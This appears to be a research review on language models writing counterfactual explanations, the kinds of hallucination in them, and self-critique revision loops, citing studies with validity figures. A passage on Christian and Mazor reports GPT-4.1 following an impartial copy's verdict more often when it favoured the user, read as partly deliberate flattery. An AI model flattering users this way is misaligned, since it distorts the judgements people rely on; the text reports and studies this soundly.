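# Language models that critique and revise their own counterfactual explanations, and the effect on hallucination

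## Counterfactual explanations, hallucination in them, and the revision loop

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's output by describing a changed input that would have led to a different output. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg and predicts a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to change for the prediction to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110 mmHg. The record with the lower reading is the counterfactual, and the difference between the two records is the explanation.

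In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their opening example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before trying again. Such explanations don't require looking inside the model, because a counterfactual describes how the output depends on external facts.

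Language models can now write counterfactual explanations in ordinary prose, both for their own decisions and for those of other programs. Their first drafts often contain errors, and a common remedy is to give the model criticism of the draft and ask for a revision. Experiments are needed to tell whether revision removes the false content, leaves it in place or adds more, and the results depend considerably on what counts as false and where the criticism comes from.

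### The definition, and who explains whom

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the usual formula. Write x for the original input, f for the model whose prediction needs explaining, and d for some measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual x′ is then the solution to:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

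The counterfactual x′ is the input nearest to x that would get a different output. Wachter and colleagues instead look for an input that gets a particular output y′. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where λ sets the weight on the gap between the output and y′, and they raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. An ordinary optimiser can do this when the input is a few numbers.

Nobody can run that search over all possible English texts. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) skip the optimisation and ask the model for a counterfactual, and most work with language models does something similar. The model's answer is therefore a guess at what the formula defines as a good counterfactual.

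The language model that writes the counterfactual (the generator) need not be the model it explains, and the literature contains three arrangements. In the simplest, called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, one model makes a prediction and then edits the input so that its own prediction would change. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that because the same weights do both jobs, the generator could in principle simulate its own classifying behaviour. It may not do so in practice.

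A language model can also write counterfactuals for a separate text classifier. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the classifier is BERT, a much smaller and older language model. The model that writes the counterfactuals shares no weights with BERT, so it can use only its general knowledge of the task and whatever information the researchers give it about the classifier.

The remaining arrangement puts another program between the language model and the counterfactual. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system for molecules, LLM-GCE. The language model writes a sentence about the chemical groups the altered molecule should contain. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, then constructs the molecule by turning its input into a compact code and building an output from that code. An error in the result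 may come from the sentence or from the construction.

### Validity, flips and distance

A counterfactual is valid if the explained model really gives the target output on it, that is, if f(x′) = y′. The validity of a method is the share of its counterfactuals that pass. Many papers report a looser quantity, the label flip rate, which counts any change of label:

label flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

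Here N is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. Kalyvas and colleagues call this "faithfulness", but other authors use that word for something else, so comparing papers requires checking the formula each one uses.

With two labels, the flip rate equals validity, because a review that stops being negative can only become positive. With three or more, the flip rate can be much higher than validity, because it also counts changes to the wrong label. It can never be lower, since every valid counterfactual is also a flip. One dataset that Wang and colleagues use sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. If the generator has to turn a World story into a Sports story and the classifier labels the result Business, the label has flipped, but the statement "this edit would have made it Sports" is false. Rewrites that moved the classifier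 to one of the three other topics at random would have a flip rate of 100% and an average validity of one third. Wang and colleagues' procedure stops when the classifier returns the target label or after a set number of revisions, but the rate they publish counts any change of label.

The gap is even wider when the output is a number. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a school arithmetic problem about a box of sweets, and it correctly answered 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when given it as a new problem. The revision counts as a flip because the model's answer changed, but it fails as a counterfactual for 25.

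When a model explains itself, f(x′) also depends on the rest of the conversation. A chat model may return the opposite label merely because the user has just asked for a text that fits that label. Madsen and colleagues therefore run the check in a separate session, and Mayne and colleagues also require a new context window. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compute validity both with and without the earlier turns and find that the choice makes a large difference. Only the check in a fresh context shows how the model would treat the altered input on its own. A separate classifier such as BERT does not have this problem because it keeps no conversation.

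Minimality, the other half of the definition, has no single agreed measure. For text, a common choice is normalised edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the longer text. Counting in words, one replacement in a ten-word review gives 0.1. Another choice is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode roughly what a sentence means. The two measures can disagree, because replacing "terrible" with "great" is a small edit that changes the meaning a lot, while a careful paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning nearly the same.

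For tables of numbers, Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to read. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which divides each difference by the feature's range and averages over the features.

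The distance between an input and its counterfactual doesn't show whether a smaller edit would also have changed the prediction. To find out, Mayne and colleagues build datasets of fewer than 2,000 possible inputs and run the model on every one. This identifies the nearest input that changes the prediction, so they can report the excess distance, which is how much further away the model's own counterfactual is. If the model in the blood-pressure case switched to low risk at 128 mmHg, the answer "110" would be valid but 18 mmHg too far. In an extreme case, a generator can set every feature of a house to its maximum, which almost guarantees a high predicted price. That counterfactual is valid but gives almost no information about where the model's prediction changes.

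Mayne et al. and Dehghanighobadi et al. both average distance over valid counterfactuals only. This seems right, since otherwise a generator that changed nothing would get a perfect distance score, but it means readers need the validity figure to interpret the distance figure.

### Three kinds of hallucinated content

Surveys of hallucination usually compare a model's output with a source text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates output that contradicts the source from output that adds material the source does not support. Neither category fits counterfactuals well, because they depart from their source on purpose. The figure of 110 mmHg, for example, is meant to contradict the patient's record. A counterfactual explanation can still falsely claim that the edit changes the prediction, include false content in the altered input or the text around it, or give a false reason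 for the prediction.

A *false flip* is a counterfactual that is presented as changing the prediction but does not change it. Madsen and colleagues describe a model that rejects a candidate for a senior software job and, when asked for a minimal edit that would earn a "yes", replaces the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. The model does answer "yes" to the edited résumé in a new session. Had it answered "no" again, the edit would have been a false flip, and a reader would have wrongly believed that the degree decided the outcome. The test is to run the counterfactual through the model being explained, in a fresh context if that model also generated the counterfactual. The sweets problem is similar, except that the answer does change but not to the promised value, so only a test against the target catches it.

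*Unsupported content* is material that is impossible or has no basis in the input. He and colleagues show a molecule that their classifier would place in the desired class of drugs active against AIDS, although its bonds break the rules of valence and it could not exist as a stable compound. They test for this with a feasibility check, in which they recompute their scores using only chemically stable molecules.

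Methods other than language models also produce such content. Wachter and colleagues ran their optimiser on law-school data in which race took only the values 0 and 1, and it returned values such as 0.3 and 0.9. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's nearest counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the distance measure brought the grades back into range. The equivalent in prose might be an explanation that refers to a patient's diabetes when the record mentions none. Detecting that error requires comparing the text with the record, and medical and literary plausibility have no general rule comparable to the valence rules of chemistry.

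A *wrong reason* is an explanation that names a cause which did not drive the prediction. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for wrong reasons in which researchers alter the input and examine the model's written explanation. In one example, the model must judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. The premise describes a man in a black suit, the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit", and the model answers "neutral". When the researchers change the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains, "A man is not a tall person". The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the prediction.

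*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies a simpler version to recent language models. GPT inserts random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.

Atanasova and colleagues also test the reverse direction by building a new input from the stated reason and checking whether the model makes the same prediction. In one example, the model predicted "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it predicted "entailment", so the stated reason could not have been enough for the original prediction.

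The paper describes its test as incomplete. The test covers only reasons exposed by an insertion, and it depends on finding insertions that change the model's prediction. An inserted word may also act indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. Passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since the explanation can mention an inserted word such as "blue" and still misdescribe the model's other reasons.

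A counterfactual can pass any one of these tests and fail another. The unstable molecule is valid because it reaches the desired class, but it is impossible. The revised sweets problem makes sense as arithmetic but is invalid.

Wrong reasons are harder to detect. Suppose a generator lowers both a patient's blood pressure and his cholesterol, the prediction changes to low risk, and the explanation attributes the change to blood pressure. Re-running the model confirms that the two edits together change the prediction, but finding out which one was responsible requires testing each separately. A model may also rely on blood pressure even though its counterfactual lowers the reading by too little to change the prediction. Even a valid, realistic counterfactual that changes a single feature reveals only one dependency among several. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes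 a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Counterfactual edits can match human judgement more closely while describing the model less well. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how often a model's edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as relevant. Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing raised that overlap but lowered the flip rate.

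Studies of revision report validity or flip rate. Wang and colleagues also report similarity, fluency and user ratings, and He and colleagues also report distance and the feasibility check. A rise in validity or flip rate means fewer false flips, but it alone doesn't show whether unsupported content and wrong reasons changed.

### The revision loop

The general loop has five parts. The generator writes a draft, and a critique step evaluates it. Some of that evaluation goes back to the generator as feedback, the generator writes a revision, and a stopping rule determines whether to repeat the loop. Critique and feedback are worth distinguishing because the critique can contain more information than the generator receives. For example, a classifier may compute a probability for every label, while the generator is told only that its attempt failed.

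The best-known template is Self-Refine, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, who developed it on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A single model M fills every role and needs no further training, only three prompts. With ‖ standing for joining texts end to end, the steps are:

- draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

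The revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Worked examples in the feedback prompt steer the model towards comments that identify a particular phrase and propose a concrete change. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the model that wrote the draft signals in its feedback that the draft is finished, for example by giving it a high enough score. Critique and feedback are the same text here.

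One of Self-Refine's tasks, reversing the sentiment of a review, comes close to writing counterfactuals. In the paper's example, the original review calls the food fantastic and the draft calls it disappointing. The feedback asks for more negative sentiment, and the revision calls the food utterly terrible. But the task has no prediction to explain, and no classifier checks the label. If "disappointing" already changed a classifier's label, "utterly terrible" would add nothing to validity and might well make the edit less minimal. A loop for counterfactuals therefore has a natural stopping point that Self-Refine lacks, which is when the explained model returns the target label. Ending there is called early stopping.

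*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many variants of the revision loop. Some systems skip the written feedback and prompt the model directly for a better version. Others use a different model to write the feedback.

The most important distinction is where the feedback comes from. Feedback is intrinsic when the generator produces it from its own knowledge, as in Self-Refine. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without other help. External feedback adds information from outside the generator. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, lists the usual sources as other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, stores of knowledge, and evaluation metrics. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does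 Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the two need separate treatment because a gain made with external feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

In self-explanation, a model writes a counterfactual about its own behaviour, and researchers can then run the same model on that counterfactual in a fresh context. For the purpose of catching false flips, it seems better to class this re-run as external feedback, even though the resulting label comes from the same weights that wrote the counterfactual. Unlike the generator's opinion of its own draft, the label measures the behaviour being explained.

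The availability of external feedback also differs between the three kinds of hallucinated content. In arithmetic or factual questions, feedback on whether an answer is right usually requires someone who already knows the answer, and Kamoi and colleagues dismiss experiments that use such feedback as unrealistic. For false flips, the explained model's output determines the correct answer, so anyone who can run the model can check. For unsupported content, such feedback exists only where somebody has written a checker, as chemists have for valence. For wrong reasons, it is normally unavailable because the true causes of a prediction are unknown, so a loop has to rely on indirect tests like the inserted word or on the generator's own criticism.

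## How often first drafts are wrong, and whether the model can tell

A revision loop is useful only if first drafts are often wrong, and a loop that relies on self-criticism also requires the model to recognise which drafts are wrong. Self-generated counterfactual explanations give the clearest evidence on both points, because researchers can run the model on its own draft and check whether it makes the prediction the draft was meant to produce. This check detects only drafts that fail to produce that prediction, not other false content, so the measured error rates are lower limits on how many drafts contain something false.

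### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The last two are the newest, from April 2025. Each model made binary predictions on three datasets. For the income data, it predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age and education. For the house data, it predicted whether the price was above $1.5 million, based on floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The heart disease data listed age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol.

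The income data contains 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The researchers had already run each model on every possible input, so they could check a counterfactual by looking up one row.

They then asked for counterfactuals in two ways. With the first prompt, they simply told the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. With the second, they asked for the smallest revision that would do this, explained how to calculate the distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one prediction and inputs that get the other. For every valid counterfactual they computed:

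excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x* is the nearest input on which the model's prediction changes, and d is Gower's distance, which runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite extremes of the dataset. They also counted exact matches, the share of all inputs for which the model found a nearest valid counterfactual. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Dataset | Edit requested | Valid | Excess distance (valid only) | Exact match |
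|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | any | 95.6% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

On the income data, asking for minimal edits cut average validity from 97.14% to 36.30%, so almost two thirds of the drafts didn't change the model's prediction as they claimed to. On house prices, four in five drafts failed this way. Exact matches averaged 2.89% without the request for minimal edits and 14.9% with it, and no model got above 32% on any dataset.

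The high validity under the first prompt comes from edits so large that they could hardly fail. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

Validity also doesn't measure plausibility here. The income data contains every combination of attributes, including a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and a counterfactual describing that person would count as valid if the prediction changed.

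The trade-off persisted when Mayne and colleagues varied the experiment. They tried twenty rewordings of each prompt and three other distance measures with Llama 3.3 70B, and reran all the models with more random sampling. No model reliably produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal in any of these tests.

Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals don't seem to come from answers that shift with the wording of a question. Across 50 wordings of the income question, its predictions varied only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50. An inability to calculate distance doesn't seem to explain o3's failures either. In a test where guessing would score 25%, o3 picked the nearest of four candidates 100% of the time and the DeepSeek models about 99%, while the weaker models managed only 58–72%. Yet o3's minimal counterfactuals were valid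 only 32–50% of the time, and it seems not to know where its own prediction changes.

### Validity by task and by model size

With ordinary text, results depend heavily on the task. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Two datasets cover decisions or predictions about people, two cover sentiment, one covers how pairs of sentences relate, and one covers school arithmetic. For the classification tasks, they picked the target label at random from the labels the model had not chosen. For arithmetic, the target was the model's original answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10. They checked every counterfactual in a fresh context and again with the earlier conversation included. The table gives the median model's validity, with the range in brackets.

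| Task | Fresh context | Earlier turns in view |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94% (42–99) | 86% (32–100) |
| Hypothetical decisions about a person | 84% (33–90) | 67% (9–90) |
| Financial tweets | 82% (65–88) | 94% (35–100) |
| Sentence pairs | 72% (23–91) | 86% (29–98) |
| Income from census records | 53% (0–100) | 99% (0–100) |
| School arithmetic | 4% (0–13) | 54% (17–86) |

The zeros for census records come from Gemma 2 9B, which almost never produced a usable counterfactual on that task. For arithmetic, most models produced a revised problem more than 90% of the time, so a shortage of counterfactuals doesn't explain the low figures.

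Madsen and colleagues help explain the spread by arguing that a model may not need any knowledge of itself to write a valid counterfactual. If it both classifies and edits texts roughly as people do, its edits and its classifications will agree. For example, replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review should change the label given by almost any competent classifier. In the paper's tests on four datasets, counterfactuals from Llama 2 70B worked only for film reviews. General knowledge helps less when the outcome depends on a peculiarity of the model, such as the exact floor area at which it starts calling a house expensive.

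Model size also matters, at least among small models. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Both tasks had two labels, so the reported flip rate equals validity. Averaged over three prompts, validity on film reviews rose from 4.2% for the smallest Llama model to 89.3% for the largest, and from 12.4% to 87.3% for Qwen. In a regression controlling for dataset, model family and prompt, validity rose by 11.9 percentage points for each doubling of size (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7).

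That slope is not a reliable guide to larger models. With the plain prompt, Llama's validity on film reviews rose from 43.7% at 3 billion parameters to 79.9% at 8 billion, but reached only 82.4% at 70 billion, after about three more doublings in size. This flattening may partly explain why Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest open model has 27 billion parameters, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance.

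Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, which appears to contradict the finding on size. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. With the plain prompt and a fresh context, the larger model did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons and the smaller in five, with one tie.

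The large models tested by Kalyvas and colleagues reached 80–95% validity even though their prompts also asked for minimal edits, probably because they were editing film reviews rather than numbers. The smallest possible edit to a review is one word, which can change the meaning by much more than is needed to change the label, whereas a number can be changed by a step too small to affect the label.

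Both text studies also tried a prompt in which the model first lists the words that caused its prediction and then changes only those. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of edits that fell inside passages humans had marked as evidence. Averaged over their 20 combinations of dataset and model, this share rose from 40% with the plain prompt to 46% with reasons first.

Validity didn't rise with it. Their best prompt for validity, which averaged 65%, kept the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual in one conversation. Asking for reasons first averaged 63%, about the same as the plain prompt at 62%. Asking for reasons lowered validity most clearly in the larger Qwen models, where the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 94.0% with the plain prompt to 82.9% on film reviews. A similar prompt lowered validity in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and task that Dehghanighobadi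 and colleagues tested, although it raised Mistral Small's validity on arithmetic from 0% to more than 70%. The words a model lists as its reasons may therefore match what a person would pick without being the words that drive its prediction, so an edit confined to them looks convincing but can still be a false flip.

### What a critic has to check

The arithmetic problem about the box of sweets shows that there are two different things a critic could check. In the version Dehghanighobadi and colleagues print, Ken is making a care package for his brother. He pours in jelly beans until the box weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. If the starting weight is w, the final weight is:

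2 × (3w + 2) = 6w + 4

With w = 2 this gives 16. In its revision, Llama 3.1 70B aimed for 25 but set w to 3, which gives 22. It then answered 26.

A critic that checks the arithmetic would notice that 22 is not 25. It could solve 6w + 4 = 25 and suggest a starting weight of 3.5 pounds. That would be good feedback if the aim were a school exercise with the answer 25.

But the counterfactual is meant to explain Llama's behavior, so it is valid only if Llama answers 25. A critic would have to predict Llama's answer, including any mistakes. Llama had just answered 26 to a problem whose correct answer is 22, so it might not answer 25 to the corrected version. And if Llama had miscalculated and answered 25 to the 3-pound problem, the draft would have been valid, but a critic that checked the arithmetic would have rejected it.

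The same distinction applies to classification, though it is easier to overlook there. A critic can check whether a rewritten review is positive, or whether the explained model will classify it as positive. The answers match when the review is clear-cut and the model is accurate, but they can differ on borderline inputs, and a minimal counterfactual is borderline by design. General tests of self-correction on factual text and reasoning involve the first kind of check, so success on them wouldn't establish that a model can catch its own false flips.

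### Judging a draft with the earlier turns in view

A model that critiques its own draft usually does so in the same conversation, with the original input, its first prediction and the target label still in context. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that this can distort the model's answers. On arithmetic, median validity rose from 4% in a fresh context to 54% with the earlier turns included, and Mistral Small's rose from 0% to 86%. If Mistral Small had checked its drafts by solving them again in the same conversation, it would have approved 86% of them, even though all of them were false flips.

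Keeping the earlier turns in view can distort a draft's apparent validity in either direction. It raised apparent validity in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and task, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in four. On film reviews, the DeepSeek-R1 model's figure fell from 92% to 54%, so the same method of self-criticism would have led to the revision of many valid drafts. A fixed correction for optimism wouldn't remove the error, because its direction varies with the model and the task.

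A model might still do better if told to disregard the earlier turns. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested something very close to this on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset and varied the race and gender of the person described to get 520 prompts. In each scenario, someone must make a yes-or-no decision about that person, such as whether to approve a loan. They also ran each scenario with race and gender removed, so that they could compare the model's actual answer without that information with its attempts to estimate that answer.

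The researchers measured answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". With no special instruction, telling the models a person's race and gender moved their answers by an average of 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. When the researchers asked the models to answer as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender, the average difference from the answers they actually gave without that information was larger, at 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. The models' estimates of their counterfactual answers were therefore less accurate than their ordinary answers.

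In another condition, the researchers put the redacted scenario into the conversation and told the model to consider only that text. A model critiquing its own finished counterfactual is in nearly the same position. The gaps were 3.81 and 7.25 logits, still well above those with no instruction. These figures don't translate directly into false flips, because a shift in logits doesn't always turn a "yes" into a "no". But having the exact counterfactual text in view was not enough for either model to reproduce its own response to it.

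The method that worked gave the model a tool for sending a prompt to a copy of itself in a fresh context. When given the copy's answer to a correctly redacted scenario, both models mostly adopted it, and their answers moved closer to the truly blind ones than under any other method. They used the tool less often when the choice was left to them. When asked what they would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 called its copy 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. Some calls still contained gendered pronouns, and some left out the question.

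The models didn't always follow the copy, even when they had correct information from it. In a second experiment, they had to take sides in disputes between the user and another person, after seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this as partly deliberate flattery. In a revision loop, a program should therefore read the label from the fresh context and apply the stopping rule itself, so that the generator can't overrule the result.

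### Asking the model to predict its own answer

To write a valid minimal counterfactual without outside help, a model has to predict how it would respond to an input it hasn't yet answered. Mayne and colleagues found no sign of such prediction in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the working that the model writes out before its answer. The model discussed what makes houses expensive and compared distances competently, but it treated the boundary as belonging to some outside pricing system and never addressed whether its own answer would change.

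So they wrote a prompt that makes the model carry out a complete revision loop in its head. It has six steps:

1. Propose a revised input.
2. Imagine seeing that input in a new context, and predict your own answer.
3. Decide from this prediction whether the revision is valid.
4. If it is valid, move the candidate closer to the original; if not, move it further away.
5. Repeat until you have evaluated at least five candidates.
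6. Choose the nearest candidate that you judged valid.

If the predictions at the second step were accurate, the procedure would close in on the boundary, much as a person finds a number by asking "higher or lower?". But all the feedback comes from the model itself, so the result can be no better than its predictions.

On the house data, DeepSeek-R1 70B's validity rose from 21.44% to 23.34%, so more than three quarters of the drafts were still false flips. The edits in its valid counterfactuals became slightly larger, with average excess distance growing from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that the predictions in the traces were often wrong.

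One published trace shows how such a prediction comes about. The model had placed a 10,000-square-foot house above $1.5 million. It identifies cutting the area to 9,500 square feet as the smallest single change available, then writes that, according to its "internal model", the smaller house would probably fall below $1.5 million. Its only reasons are that area is an important factor and that 500 square feet might be enough. The model has substituted plausible reasoning about house prices for a prediction about its own behavior.

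Mayne and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. A language model first learns to predict text, which rewards knowledge of the outside world. Later training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, rewards good answers. Neither stage rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would say in a separate conversation, so training does little to develop that ability. They leave open whether the limit is fundamental, and think new training objectives will probably be necessary. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they didn't train any models.

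Christian and Mazor are more pessimistic, arguing that a model can hardly ever simulate itself with high fidelity because, as the simulating model becomes more capable, so does the model it has to simulate. This seems too strong as an objection to self-criticism in general, since a critic needs to predict only the final label, which may require much less than reproducing the whole computation behind it.

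### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Several groups have since tried the kind of training that was missing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to say whether and how an answer would change if someone removed part of the input, such as a hint pointing to one of the options. They found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The trained model was explaining a fixed copy of itself from before this training.

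In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model's descriptions of itself keep up with changes in its behaviour, using Qwen3-8B. They recorded how the model's answers changed when they removed a cue, then trained it to describe those changes while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. On test questions where the old and new behaviour required different descriptions, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals, although no training example had described the new behaviour. When the researchers dropped the penalty, the model's descriptions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

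On the multiple-choice task, the trained model correctly described the effect of removing the hint about 88% of the time. It made far fewer errors than DeepSeek did in its traces, but its task is also much easier. The model is given the edit, which is always a deletion, and every question contains the same kind of cue. A model that generates counterfactuals has to find its own edit that leads to a particular label. Guo and colleagues call their setting deliberately narrow and say it remains open whether broader training would generalise in the same way.

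Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used much more varied material. Their system searches a model's responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused it.

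From thousands of such investigations, they built yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The "no" edits are hard to rule out because each was a hypothesis that had seemed worth testing. Models trained on questions about their own behaviour became substantially better at answering new ones, including questions from a different source of prompts. They also improved on tests with planted hints, which were not part of the training.

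This is the best evidence so far that the failure Mayne and colleagues found depends partly on training. But Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and only 2 on a more general set of questions, so success with one kind of cue can be misleading. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the results were mixed. An outside model reading the transcript predicted no better when it also had tools for inspecting the target model's internal activity.

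Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to introspection. *Looking Inward*, a study by Binder and colleagues, found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a rival reading, in which models are better at predicting whatever resembles them, and a model resembles itself most. One result from Li and colleagues fits that reading. At describing what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

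*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that models that accurately report preferences acquired in training may be recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the process that produces their decisions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged self-access mixed.

This dispute doesn't matter for a revision loop, because a critic that predicts the label correctly is useful whether it does so by introspection, by resemblance or from memory. But the critic has to be accurate near the decision boundary, where these studies provide the least evidence. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with middling effects, and a minimal counterfactual may well be such an edit.

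Running the counterfactual is another way to catch false flips, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. It takes one extra query and no special training. Self-prediction is more useful before a draft exists, when it could guide the generator towards a promising edit, or when a model's account of its behaviour suggests a cause that nobody had thought to test.

### Handing the judgement to another model

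If the generator judges its own drafts poorly, a different model could judge them instead. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) investigated which model to choose. Five generators from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families rewrote news items, film reviews and sentence pairs to change their labels. Fifteen models then classified the rewritten texts, and the researchers compared the label flip rates with those from a study in which 90 people labelled 45 counterfactuals for each combination of generator and dataset.

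The judges that came closest to the human results were models from a different family that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. They gave the best match with people about twice as often as the worst. Independent models that had been fine-tuned on the dataset gave the worst match about twice as often as the best, even though they were generally the most accurate on the original classification tasks. Being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of altered examples, which may not clearly fit either label.

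Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by 22.78 percentage points on average. For sentence pairs, people thought that every sampled counterfactual had changed its label, while the judges' flip rates were 14 to 62 points lower. But for film reviews, most judges' flip rates were higher than the human rate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an automatic pipeline still needs human oversight.

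They say in a footnote, however, that their advice is for people who want extra training data. A rewritten review added to a training set needs its true label, and human readers are a reasonable standard for that. But explaining a prediction requires knowing how the explained model classifies the rewritten review, and an independent judge can't show that, however well it agrees with people.

In one of their results, Llama 3 70B rewrote film reviews using one of the two methods and classified about 86% of the rewrites as having changed sentiment, while people judged that 42% had. More than half of the rewrites would therefore have doubtful labels if used as training data, but most would still be valid explanations of Llama 3 70B's own predictions, because that model's label does change.

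## Feedback from a classifier: revising counterfactual text about molecules

In LLM-GCE, the molecular system built by He and colleagues, the feedback comes from the classifier being explained, which predicts a chemical property. After each attempt, the language model receives the resulting molecule and the classifier's probability, then suggests a change. He and colleagues introduced this "dynamic feedback" specifically to reduce hallucination. The finished counterfactuals contain no false flips but much unsupported content, and it is hard to tell how much the feedback contributed to either result.

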